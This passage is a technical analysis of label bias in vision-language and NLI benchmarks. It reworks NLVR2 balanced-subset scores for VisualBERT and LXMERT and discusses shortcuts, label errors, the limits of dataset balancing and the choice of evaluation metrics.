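| Public test | VisualBERT | 67.0% | 65.7% | 68.6% |
| | LXMERT | 74.5% | 73.1% | 76.0% |
| Unreleased test | VisualBERT | 67.3% | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| | LXMERT | 76.2% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

Suhr and Artzi reason that a model is not exploiting the bias if it does as well on the balanced subset as on the full set. On the development and public test sets, the balanced score is 0.9 to 1.4 points lower than the full score. On the unreleased test set, the balanced score is no lower for either model, and it is 0.4 points higher for LXMERT. They conclude that the two models largely do not exploit latent visual bias, and that results on the new subsets confirm the models' gains over earlier systems.

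The scores support the claim about gains better than the claim about bias. Comparing the balanced score with the full score understates any effect of bias, so a drop of about one point doesn't show that the effect is negligible.

### Why the full score is a weak comparison

The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of VisualBERT and LXMERT are new. They use only the accuracies in the table and the item counts for the development set.

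The full score is a weighted average of the accuracies on three groups of items. In the development set, 33% of the items are balanced, 51% are unbalanced and 16% are single-occurrence items, so

full = 0.33 × balanced + 0.51 × unbalanced + 0.16 × single-occurrence.

Comparing the full and balanced scores understates how much accuracy differs between the balanced items and the rest, because the balanced items count toward both scores. The full score always differs from the balanced score by 67% as much as accuracy on the remaining items does. For VisualBERT, accuracy on the other 4,682 items is 68.1%, which is 2.1 points above the balanced score, but the full score is only 1.4 points above it.

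The other problem is that the full score includes the single-occurrence items, which belong to neither subset. Suhr and Artzi don't report accuracy on these items, but it can be calculated from the published scores because the full score is a weighted average. For VisualBERT, 67.4% of 6,982 items is about 4,706 correct answers. Subtracting the 1,518 correct answers on balanced items and the 2,461 on unbalanced items leaves 727 correct answers on the 1,120 single-occurrence items, or 64.9%. The same calculation for LXMERT gives 72.0%. Rounding in the published scores could change either figure by up to 0.6 points.

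Both models therefore did worse on single-occurrence items than on either subset. These items pull the full score down toward the balanced score and hide part of the gap. On the unreleased test set, LXMERT's balanced and unbalanced scores are both higher than its full score, by almost the same amount, because its accuracy on single-occurrence items is low. Comparing only the balanced and full scores might wrongly suggest that LXMERT does especially well when bias cannot help.

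#### What the single-occurrence items suggest about difficulty

Guessing labels from the photographs cannot explain why the single-occurrence items have the lowest accuracy. An image pair that occurs once can still tend toward one label. If single-occurrence pairs have the same mix of tendencies as repeated ones, a guesser who knows the tendencies should be as accurate on them as on the balanced and unbalanced items combined. The same should be true of a model that sometimes guesses this way, if the groups are otherwise equally difficult.

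| | Balanced and unbalanced items combined | Single-occurrence items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 67.9% | 64.9% | 3.0 points |
| LXMERT | 75.5% | 72.0% | 3.5 points |

The differences are 1.9 and 2.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one for VisualBERT. If the items in the two test sets divide among the three groups in the same proportions as the development items, the test results follow the same pattern. VisualBERT would score about 65% on the single-occurrence items of the public test and 64% on those of the unreleased test, and LXMERT would score about 73% and 74%.

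The likely reason is that these items are harder. Many image pairs occur only once because the label checks removed their other item, which tends to happen when photographs or sentences are confusing. Whatever the reason, scores on different groups of NLVR2 items can apparently differ by about three points even when label tendencies aren't the cause. The gap between the balanced and unbalanced subsets is no larger, so it could also come from a difference in difficulty.

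### Testing the gaps

Comparing the balanced and unbalanced subsets directly is better because they share no items and both exclude single-occurrence items. On the development set, the gap between them is 3.1 points for VisualBERT and 2.4 for LXMERT. If the items are independent, the standard errors of these gaps are 1.25 and 1.16 points, which gives *z* values of about 2.5 and 2.1 (*p* ≈ 0.014 and 0.038). Both gaps would then be significant at the 5% level.

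Comparing the balanced items with all the remaining ones gives a *z* of only 1.7 for VisualBERT and 1.2 for LXMERT, so this comparison alone shows no significant difference for either model. The balanced and full scores share 2,300 items, and the common mistake of treating them as independent lowers *z* to 1.2 and 0.9.

Testing the other sets requires an assumption about the sizes of their subsets, which Suhr and Artzi do not report. With the same sizes as in the development set, the results are:

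| Set | VisualBERT: gap | *z* | LXMERT: gap | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3.1 points | 2.5 | 2.4 points | 2.1 |
| Public test | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Unreleased test | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

None of the individual gaps would be significant after Holm's correction for six comparisons, but both averages remain significant after correction for two. The near absence of a gap on the unreleased test set is only weak reassurance, because sampling error alone would often make three sets differ this much (with a probability of about 0.39 for VisualBERT and 0.14 for LXMERT). The two small gaps on that set are also not independent evidence, because both models answered the same items, and both gaps would shrink if the balanced items happened to be easy.

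Clustering could make the estimates of these gaps either less or more precise. If related items increased the variance of the gap by 12%, LXMERT's gap on the development set would no longer be significant, while VisualBERT's would remain significant with an increase of up to 59%. But sets of photographs with items in both subsets can also reduce the variance. Determining which effect is larger requires the models' answers to individual items.

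### Converting a gap into reliance on the bias

Whether a gap of 3.1 points is small depends on how large it could have been. Suppose that a model guesses from the label tendencies for a share *x* of the image pairs, and that such a guesser is right on a share *u* of the unbalanced items. If the model's accuracy on the remaining items is the same in both subsets, then

gap = *x* × (*u* − 0.5).

*u* is about 88% if the bias is spread evenly and 68% if it is concentrated in a few image pairs. In the even case, each label has a 0.73 chance of going in the favoured direction and a 0.27 chance of going the other way. Two labels therefore both go in the favoured direction with probability 0.73² and both go the other way with probability 0.27², so the favoured direction accounts for 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²), or 88%, of the pairs with identical labels. With concentrated bias, *u* is lower because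 most of the unbalanced pairs have matching labels by chance.

| Development set | VisualBERT | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Reliance if the bias is spread evenly | 8% of image pairs | 6% |
| Reliance if the bias is concentrated | 18% | 14% |

So a gap that looks negligible can mean that a model answers one image pair in twelve, or even one in six, without using the sentence. The uncertainty is also large, since the 95% interval for VisualBERT's gap runs from 0.6 to 5.6 points, which corresponds to 2% to 31% of the image pairs across the two distributions.

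These figures assume that the model has learned the label tendencies perfectly. The same gap implies more reliance on those tendencies if the model has learned them only roughly, or if the photographs reveal only part of them. It implies less reliance, and possibly none, if the unbalanced items are easier for some unrelated reason.

The effect on the score is easier to estimate. Of the items with repeated image pairs, 61% are unbalanced, and the guesser has no advantage over a coin flip on the rest, so its advantage on the whole set is 61% of its advantage on the unbalanced subset. Multiplying a model's gap by 0.61 therefore gives the points that bias adds to its score, compared with flipping a coin for the same image pairs. This is 1.9 points for VisualBERT and 1.5 for LXMERT, however the bias is distributed. Both models would remain far above chance without those points, so Suhr and Artzi's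 conclusion holds up in this sense.

### Comparing two models

Benchmarks are often used mainly to rank models, and bias matters for ranking only if some models benefit from it more than others. One can check this by subtracting one model's gap from the other's. The difference is 3.1 − 2.4 = 0.7 points on the development set and zero on the public test.

It is equivalent to ask whether one model's lead changes between the subsets:

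| Set | LXMERT's lead: full | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 7.5 points | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Public test | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Unreleased test | 8.9 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

LXMERT's lead over VisualBERT is at least as large on the balanced items as on the unbalanced ones, so it does not come from learning the label tendencies better. Both models were tested on the same items, so a difference in difficulty between the subsets affects both and largely cancels out. Comparing the leads therefore gives stronger evidence than either model's gap between the subsets alone.

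LXMERT is much more accurate than VisualBERT, so its smaller gap may mean only that it makes fewer errors in general. VisualBERT got 34.0% of the balanced items and 30.9% of the unbalanced ones wrong, while LXMERT got 26.0% and 23.6% wrong. Both models' error rates were therefore 9% lower on the unbalanced items. If the two models' results were unrelated, the standard error of the 0.7-point difference between their gaps would be 1.7 points, so the difference could also be due to chance.

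### How a balanced score can hide reliance

A model can get a high overall score on balanced items even if it depends heavily on a shortcut. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (Zhou and Bansal, 2020) gives an example from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. The people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one of these words appears.

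Zhou and Bansal collected test items with such words and made half of them contradictions. Their model's accuracy was 69.8% on the ordinary test and 70.5% on the balanced one. On the balanced test, it answered only 45.7% of the non-contradictions correctly, which implies about 95% on the contradictions. This gap suggests that the model relied on the words, which a comparison of the two overall scores would miss. The full score did not show this because most of the ordinary test consists of other items that are hard for other reasons.

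They then trained a version to rely less on patterns that a model can find while ignoring word order. Its accuracy on the non-contradictions rose to 56.3%, and its balanced score rose to 72.6%. Its full score, on the ordinary test, fell to 68.4%, so the more biased model would look better on the full score alone.

#### Splitting the balanced pairs by the model's own preference

NLVR2's balanced subset allows a similar split, although nobody seems to have published one. An evaluator can show the model each balanced image pair without a sentence, ask for "true" or "false" anyway, and record the answer as the model's preference for that pair. Each pair has one item whose label matches this preference and one whose label does not. If the model falls back on its preference for a share *x* of the pairs and is equally accurate on both items for the rest, its accuracy will be exactly *x* higher on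 the matching items than on the others.

With 1,150 image pairs and 66% accuracy, this comparison can detect reliance on about 5.5% of the pairs with 80% power. Comparing the balanced and unbalanced subsets can detect reliance with the same power only if it occurs on between 9% and 20% of the pairs. The split is also less vulnerable to differences in difficulty, because the same photographs appear on both sides.

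A model that says "true" to almost everything would also do better on the agreeing items. To distinguish this from a response to particular photographs, one can calculate the difference separately for image pairs where the model prefers "true" and pairs where it prefers "false", then average the two. A general preference for "true" raises one difference and lowers the other, so averaging cancels it out. The split will miss a preference that appears only when a sentence is present, and some models may refuse to answer without one.

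### Later results and current models

Suhr and Artzi proposed making the balanced subset a regular part of NLVR2 evaluation, but few researchers have reported it. An exception is *Reasoning over Vision and Language*, which tests whether LXMERT improves when it learns from ConceptNet, a network of everyday facts. The researchers added these facts during pretraining, during the later training on NLVR2 (fine-tuning), or during both. These are the scores on the public test:

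| Version of LXMERT | Full | Balanced | Unbalanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ConceptNet | 71.31% | 70.34% | 72.45% | 2.11 points |
| ConceptNet in pretraining | 71.61% | 71.11% | 72.60% | 1.49 |
| ConceptNet in fine-tuning | 70.82% | 69.86% | 72.35% | 2.49 |
| ConceptNet in both | 72.59% | 72.12% | 73.71% | 1.59 |

The paper treats a drop from the full to the balanced score as the sign of reliance on bias. The four versions drop by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and the paper concludes that none relies on bias to an undesirable degree. The gaps between the balanced and unbalanced scores are about two to three times as large as these drops, and close to what Suhr and Artzi found for the original LXMERT on average.

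The four versions rank the same in every column, so bias does not affect which one looks best. Using ConceptNet in both stages raised the balanced score by 1.8 points and the unbalanced score by 1.3, which gives no sign that the improvement came from the bias. But differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. In its main results, *Reasoning over Vision and Language* reports a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points in the full score when the same model was trained three times with different random seeds. A comparison of gaps should therefore use several training runs as well as enough items.

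More recent work usually gives only full scores. *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, reports accuracy on the development and public test sets. Papers With Code 2's archived leaderboard, *Visual Reasoning on NLVR2 Test*, lists one accuracy figure per model, and the highest is 92.58% for BEiT-3 (2022). The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* mentions that later analyses added subsets to monitor visual bias, but subset scores for current models do not seem to have been published. Anyone with access to a model could compute them using the files that LMMs-Lab hosts.

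When accuracy is high, the same relative difference in errors produces a smaller gap between the scores. If a current model made 9% fewer errors on the unbalanced items than on the balanced ones, as VisualBERT and LXMERT did, and scored 92% on the balanced items, the gap would be only about 0.7 points. That gap would probably go undetected, because at this accuracy the development set can reliably detect only gaps of about two points or more.

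The balanced score, however, becomes more informative as it rises. Identical answers to a balanced pair always include one error, so a model with balanced accuracy *b* can answer identically on at most 2(1 − *b*) of the pairs. This limit is 68% for VisualBERT, which is too high to rule out much, but 16% for a model with 92% balanced accuracy. It requires no assumptions about label tendencies or the difficulty of the unbalanced items.

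Suhr and Artzi also recommend testing models on the older NLVR, whose makers controlled the images as well as the sentences. They warn that models pretrained on photographs may struggle with its computer-generated shapes. *A Surprising Failure?* (2024) tests multimodal language models on this benchmark. A low score on NLVR would not show that a model exploits bias in NLVR2, because the two benchmarks also test different visual skills.

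### What to report

To judge a balanced-label test, a reader needs the size of each group, all three scores with intervals, the outcomes for balanced pairs, and the scores of models that see only one input. Accuracy on single-occurrence items is also useful because it gives a rough idea of how much groups can differ in difficulty.

Single-input scores need details of their own:

- They should have intervals. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) gives 48.2% accuracy from the question alone and 47.6% from the image alone on VAD-R, its benchmark of whether an image contains enough information to answer a question. With 300 questions, the margin of error is about 5.7 points, so a weak pattern could still exist. The paper also says that it kept questions about the same image in the same fold, which tells readers that the single-input models could not simply memorise an image's label.
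- Benchmarks with several tasks should have a score for each. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) lists accuracy with images, accuracy without them and the difference, task by task. Removing the images barely changed the scores on three tasks but lowered others by up to 60 points, and an overall average would have hidden this. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B got every item right without images, although random guessing would get 20%.
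- The number of training runs matters if researchers train the single-input model. For FIBER's photograph-only accuracy, Madaan and colleagues report a spread of 0.9 points over five runs. A single run at chance may simply have failed to learn. In the experiments of Ma and Narayanan, some runs of LXMERT stayed at chance even with both inputs, and they estimate that half of all runs need more than about 2,550 complete items to improve on it. Training the same model on both inputs in the same way shows whether the method works at all.

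The template below is filled in with the published results for NLVR2's development set. The intervals treat the items as independent.

| | VisualBERT | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | Image pair, in the same order | Image pair, in the same order |
| Balanced items | 2,300 (1,150 image pairs) | 2,300 (1,150 image pairs) |
| Unbalanced items | 3,562 (1,781 image pairs) | 3,562 (1,781 image pairs) |
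| Single-occurrence items | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Full score | 67.4% ± 1.1 | 74.9% ± 1.0 |
| Balanced score | 66.0% ± 1.9 | 74.0% ± 1.8 |
| Unbalanced score | 69.1% ± 1.5 | 76.4% ± 1.4 |
| Single-occurrence score (calculated) | 64.9% ± 2.8 | 72.0% ± 2.6 |
| Unbalanced minus balanced | 3.1 ± 2.5 points | 2.4 ± 2.3 points |
| Balanced pairs with both, one or neither right | Not published | Not published |
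| Balanced pairs answered "true" twice or "false" twice | Not published | Not published |
| Score from photographs alone | Not published | At chance (Ma and Narayanan) |
| Score from sentences alone | Not published | At chance (Ma and Narayanan) |

The pair outcomes are missing, and accuracy only loosely constrains them. LXMERT's 74.0% accuracy could mean it got both items right in anywhere from 48% to 74% of the balanced pairs. Researchers can settle this by publishing each item's identifier and the model's answer, which would also let others calculate clustered intervals and test differences between models.

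## Other explanations for a gap, and for its absence

On NLVR2's development set, VisualBERT and LXMERT scored two to three points higher on the unbalanced subset than on the balanced one. Guessing from the photographs would produce such a gap, but so would easier items or fewer wrong labels in the unbalanced subset. A model with no gap may still be using a shortcut that the balanced subset doesn't control for.

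### Easier items in the unbalanced subset

An image pair ends up in the unbalanced subset when both writers picked it or both left it out, which is more likely if the photographs had an obvious contrast. Suppose two of the four image pairs show penguins in twos and the other two show whole colonies. Both writers might pick the first two and write a simple sentence about the number of penguins. Without an obvious contrast, they are more likely to choose differently and write about subtler details. The unbalanced items would then be easier for anyone, including a model that uses every sentence.

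Some of the data fit this explanation. Suhr and Artzi show an image pair that repeatedly got the same label, with the sentences "There are two penguins in the left image" and "An image contains just two penguins". Suhr and colleagues also note that writers can sometimes use a very simple sentence when the images are real photographs, such as one that names an object found only in the two chosen image pairs. Their guidelines asked writers to avoid this.

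However, a writer can describe an obvious contrast from either side. If one writer describes the penguins in twos and another describes the colonies, each of the four image pairs gets opposite labels for the two sentences, and these easy items go into the balanced subset. Obvious contrasts make the unbalanced subset easier only if writers tend to describe the same side.

One check is to compare people's accuracy on the two subsets. Suhr and colleagues collected four extra judgments for each development item, so anyone with access to them could do this without hiring more people. But people make so few errors that the check is not very sensitive. VisualBERT and LXMERT made 9% fewer errors on the unbalanced items. If people did too, their error rate would be about 3.7% on those items and 4.1% on the balanced ones. Even with all 23,000 or so judgments, the standard error of this difference would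 be about 0.26 points, so the comparison would usually fail to detect it.

Another option is to test a model that never trained on NLVR2. Such a model could not have learned which image pairs the writers preferred, so a gap in its scores would suggest differences in difficulty or label errors. Current general-purpose models would work if their training data did not include NLVR2. The comparison is most useful when the trained and untrained models have similar accuracy, because a difference in difficulty has less effect on the scores of a model that makes few errors.

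NLVR2 also allows a comparison that holds the sentences constant. If both writers agreed on exactly one choice in a complete set of photographs, that set gives both subsets items with the same two sentences. If writers chose at random, two thirds of the sets would meet this condition. A gap within these sets could not come from simpler sentences, although the image pair that both writers picked might still be an unusually clear example.

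### Wrong labels collect in the balanced subset

Suppose two sentences are both true of an image pair, but one is labeled "false" by mistake. The pair now seems to occur with both labels, so the extraction procedure puts it in the balanced subset. An error can also move a pair out of the balanced subset. But most repeated pairs in NLVR2 have matching labels, so errors move more pairs in than out, and the balanced subset is also the smaller of the two.

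The following calculation is new and assumes that 4% of labels are wrong, independently of each other. An image pair with two labels then has exactly one wrong label with probability 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 7.7%. The observed match rate of 60.8% in the development set implies a true match rate of about 62.7%. So 0.627 × 7.7%, or 4.8%, of the repeated image pairs would appear balanced even though their correct labels match.

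The balanced subset contains 39.2% of the repeated image pairs, so about 12% of its pairs (4.8 / 39.2) have one wrong label. If we include the few pairs with two wrong labels, 6.3% of the balanced items are mislabeled. The same calculation gives 2.5% for the unbalanced items.

On a wrongly labelled true/false item, a model loses credit for the right answer and gains it for the wrong one. If its true accuracy is *a* and a share *w* of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is *a* − (2*a* − 1)*w*. The gap due to label errors is therefore

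(2*a* − 1) × (*w* in the balanced subset − *w* in the unbalanced subset).

For a model with 76% true accuracy, this is 0.52 × 3.8, or about two points. The table shows how the gap depends on the error rate and the model's accuracy:

| Assumed share of wrong labels | Wrong in balanced subset | Wrong in unbalanced subset | Gap at 76% true accuracy | Gap at 95% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
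| 2% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 2.0 | 3.4 |

At a 4% error rate, wrong labels would account for about 2.0 of the 2.4 points in LXMERT's gap and 1.4 of the 3.1 points in VisualBERT's. But 4% is probably too high for the development set. It is close to the rate at which people disagreed with the final labels, and many of those disagreements must have been mistakes by the people answering. Each label also matched the writer's intention, a second check (usually by a different worker) and at least three of the four extra judgments. At a more plausible 1%, wrong labels would account for only about half a point.

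Label errors have a larger effect on the gap as models improve. A model that never made a mistake would still have a gap of 3.8 points if 4% of the labels were wrong, and 0.9 points if 1% were. For very accurate models, a small gap may therefore be due more to label errors than to the model.

Scoring the items in pairs does not solve the problem of wrong labels. If an image pair is in the balanced subset because of one wrong label, its two correct answers are the same. A perfect model gives the same answer twice and is marked right on exactly one item, just like a model that ignores the sentences. At a 4% label error rate, this would happen for about 12% of the balanced pairs.

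Other benchmarks could be affected much more. If 90% of the repeated inputs had matching labels and 2% of the labels were wrong, about 18% of the balanced items would have wrong labels, compared with 0.2% of the unbalanced ones. If exactly half of the inputs had matching labels, the errors would be spread evenly between the two groups.

Researchers can check for this problem by having people relabel a random sample from each subset without seeing the existing labels. With 500 items from each, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6.3% and 2.5%. Relabelling only the items that a model got wrong would be misleading, because it would find the errors that lowered the model's score but not those that raised it. After correcting labels, the researchers need to extract the subsets again, because correcting one label moves both items in an image pair.

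### Shortcuts that survive balancing

A small gap is also hard to interpret, because if the balanced items are easier, this can cancel out the effect of guessing from the photographs. The checks for difficulty are therefore useful even when the two scores are equal. For example, the favourable conclusion about bias in *Reasoning over Vision and Language* assumes that the balanced items are about as hard as the rest.

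#### Cues that nobody labelled

When exactly the same picture occurs with both labels, no detail of the picture can predict the label by itself. In a dataset that balances only *categories* of pictures, a detail still can, as Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) demonstrate in *DPA*. They selected photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with 288 for each combination of man or woman and sink or no sink. They then planted a cue by setting one pixel to a fixed value in some photographs. They altered more photographs of men than of women among those with a sink, and more of women than of men among those without.

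An image classifier trained on these photographs scored about 55% on test photographs without the altered pixels and 71% to 75% on those with them. It had learned to use the altered pixels even though men and women were equally common in photographs with and without sinks.

A planted cue shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary data. The evidence from unaltered backgrounds is weaker. Tokas and colleagues trained another model to predict gender from 6,156 photographs in which men and women appeared equally often with each of 12 kinds of object. As the researchers covered more of the person, the share of the prediction that came from the rest of the image rose from 46% to 49%, though some increase is expected when the person is hidden. The model seemed to use objects outside the 12 balanced kinds, such as skis.

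Researchers can also plant a cue to check whether a balanced-label test works. They could train a copy of a model on pictures that each nearly always occur with one label, then test it on new items with the same pictures. If this model shows no gap, the test is too weak to rule out reliance on the pictures in other models.

#### Cues in the combination of inputs

Balancing every input still leaves cues that depend on two inputs together. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of SNLI in which they added a code letter to each sentence. The two letters together determine the label:

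| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has A | implies | neither | contradicts |
| First sentence has C | contradicts | implies | neither |
| First sentence has E | neither | contradicts | implies |

Each letter occurs once with each label, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the code, and balancing both inputs would remove nothing. But a model that sees both can get every item right by memorising the nine combinations. A benchmark can therefore be easy to solve without understanding the text, even if models given only one input fail with either one.

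Feng and colleagues found a milder example in the original SNLI. A model given only the second sentence of each pair was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised its accuracy to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. For example, the noun "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" as contradicting a sentence about a boy smiling at a camera. In the training items, sentences about smiling at a camera were often paired with contradictory ones about crying. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to people. It could also be a sensible guess, since people usually smile for cameras.

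Evaluators can run a similar check on a balanced subset by giving a model one complete input and a crude version of the other, such as the words of a sentence in random order or a list of the objects in a photograph. If the model scores almost as well as it does with both complete inputs, the items don't require much understanding of how the two inputs relate.

In multiple-choice items, the correct option may also be longer than the others or tend to come first. Balancing the pictures changes neither pattern. Presenting the options in every order removes the advantage of position, and testing a model on the options alone can show whether their length or style reveals the answer.

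#### Cues that become stronger or act together

Removing simple cues can strengthen more complex ones. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to break the link between single words and labels in training data. In SNLI, for instance, 2,368 training items with the word "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. The researchers weighted every training item so that each of several thousand words would count about equally toward every label.

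This reduced the bias of single words in three of the four datasets tested, but in the same three, pairs of neighbouring words became better predictors of the label. In SNLI, the average distance from an even split between labels fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for single words and rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for word pairs.

Models trained on the reweighted SNLI still did better when a word occurred with its usual label than with an unusual one. The result was the same for QQP, a collection of question pairs. For the third dataset, QNLI, a model trained from scratch showed strong evidence of this bias, but models pretrained on other text did not. Serrano and colleagues report how unlikely these differences would be by chance, which doesn't show how large they are. They also suggest that items with unusual labels may be lower in quality. If so, part of the difference comes from the items, as it does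 when wrong labels collect in a balanced subset.

Several weak cues may also have a large effect when they point to the same answer. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, wrote sentence pairs with either three or five features that incline models to answer that the first sentence implies the second. The features include a high proportion of shared words and a shorter second sentence. The three labels are equally common, so the features do not help to predict the right answer. These are the scores with extended reasoning turned on:

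| Model | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 56.2% |

Stronger models have appeared since. The low scores with five features may also have another cause. In a third of these items, the first sentence describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex, and the second uses "he". The second sentence supposedly does not follow from the first, because Alex might be a woman. Many people would assume that "he" means Alex. A model that made this assumption but no other errors would score 66.7%, not far above the actual scores. Asking people to answer the same items would show how much of the difficulty comes from this ambiguity.

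A model can score well and still encode a cue in its internal representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied versions of BERT trained to rely less on known cues. One cue was that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. On items where this cue is misleading, the best training method raised accuracy from 38.9% to 75.3%. But the accuracy of a simple classifier that detected the cue from the model's internal representations also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%. The model may need to detect the cue to discount it, so this is not evidence that it still uses the cue. However, the cue remains available and could affect answers on other kinds of items.

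### Why balancing cannot remove every shortcut

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that researchers will never get rid of all such cues by balancing. They use a tiny training set as an example:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word gives away the answer. But a model could memorise the four phrases without learning what the words mean, and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". To prevent this, researchers would have to balance the phrases too, for example by adding texts in which "very good" is negative, but then the model would have nothing left to learn from. In general,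 balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all connection between the texts and their labels.

This dilemma is less serious for a test with two inputs. Researchers can balance each input separately and leave the combination unbalanced, because the combination is what they want to test. Balancing the combination too would require the same sentence to be both true and false of the same picture. The remaining problem is that a model can use the combination in a way nobody intended, as with Feng and colleagues' code letters. Schwartz and Stanovsky also accept that balancing helps remove some shortcuts.

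Schwartz and Stanovsky support their argument with the history of benchmarks whose makers removed items that existing models answered easily. On HellaSwag, for example, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. They suggest that larger models found subtler correlations. The models could also have got better at the task, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

#### Training on biased items and testing on the exceptions

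Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose making the bias in the training data stronger. A model trains only on items that fit a bias, and the researchers then test it on items that go against it. To find these, one of their methods groups similar items and looks for labels that are uncommon within each group. On MNLI, this left 79% of the training items. They trained RoBERTa on three versions of the data and tested it on the same exceptions each time:

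| Training items | Accuracy on the exceptions |
|---|---|
| All | 71.9% |
| A random 79% | 71.9% |
| The 79% that fit the bias | 50.5% |

The exceptions may be unusually hard or often mislabeled, but that can't explain the 21-point drop, because every row uses the same test items. A balanced subset and an unbalanced one contain different sets of items, so difficulty or wrong labels could explain a gap between them.

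However, the method shows how easily a model picks up a bias when the training data contain few exceptions, not whether a finished model relies on that bias. It also requires training the model, which outsiders can't do with many commercial systems. Even a few exceptions make a large difference. When Reif and Schwartz put 20% of the exceptions back into the training data, the model recovered about half of its lost accuracy. They warn that the method is less suitable for small benchmarks, because the exceptions made up only 13% to 21% of the original test sets.

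### When a tendency is useful knowledge

The label tendencies of NLVR2's image pairs come from how writers chose the pairs, so learning these tendencies doesn't help outside the benchmark. Other label tendencies reflect facts about the world. Ahmadian and colleagues give the example of proteins that bind strongly to many molecules. A model that knows which proteins do this can make better predictions about new drugs, but entity-balanced sampling is designed so that this knowledge doesn't raise the model's score. They therefore recommend using entity-balanced evaluation alongside ordinary evaluation.

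Schwartz and Stanovsky similarly argue that models that process language often need default assumptions, even though these are sometimes wrong. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so it is reasonable to assume this when a text gives no other information. A balanced test can show whether a model drops a default when the other input contradicts it, but not how often the default would have been right in ordinary use.

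The relevant score depends on the user's goal. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 of many thousands of drug-protein pairs and wants to find as many binding pairs as possible. Proteins that bind to many drugs are good choices, so the ordinary score on a realistic mix of pairs is the most relevant.

Another laboratory may want a drug for one protein. That protein's tendency is the same for every candidate, so it can't help rank them. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that if a protein has very few known drugs, a model that relies on its tendency will keep predicting that nothing binds to it, even though those few drugs may be what the researchers need to find. An entity-balanced score is more relevant here, but it also removes the drugs' tendencies, which the laboratory could use. Calculating AUROC within each protein keeps that information.

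| What the user wants to know | Most relevant score |
|---|---|
| Which of many drug-protein pairs are most likely to bind? | Ordinary score on a realistic mix of pairs |
| Which drugs bind to one particular protein? | AUROC within each protein |
| Does the model use more than how often each drug and protein binds? | Entity-balanced score, compared with a frequency rule |
| Will the model work on unfamiliar proteins? | Score on proteins unlike those in training |
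| Does the model relate sentences to photographs? | Balanced accuracy and pair accuracy |

Researchers can't always tell whether a tendency is real. A protein may have many known drugs because it binds easily or because scientists have studied it more than others. Researchers can check whether the tendency also appears in data collected differently, such as an experiment that tests every drug against every protein. The new data should also resemble the cases where people will use the model. Ahmadian and colleagues note that a virus's share of positive items can change when scientists test it on a different set of bacteria. The tendency may then be accurate for the original bacteria but misleading for the new ones.
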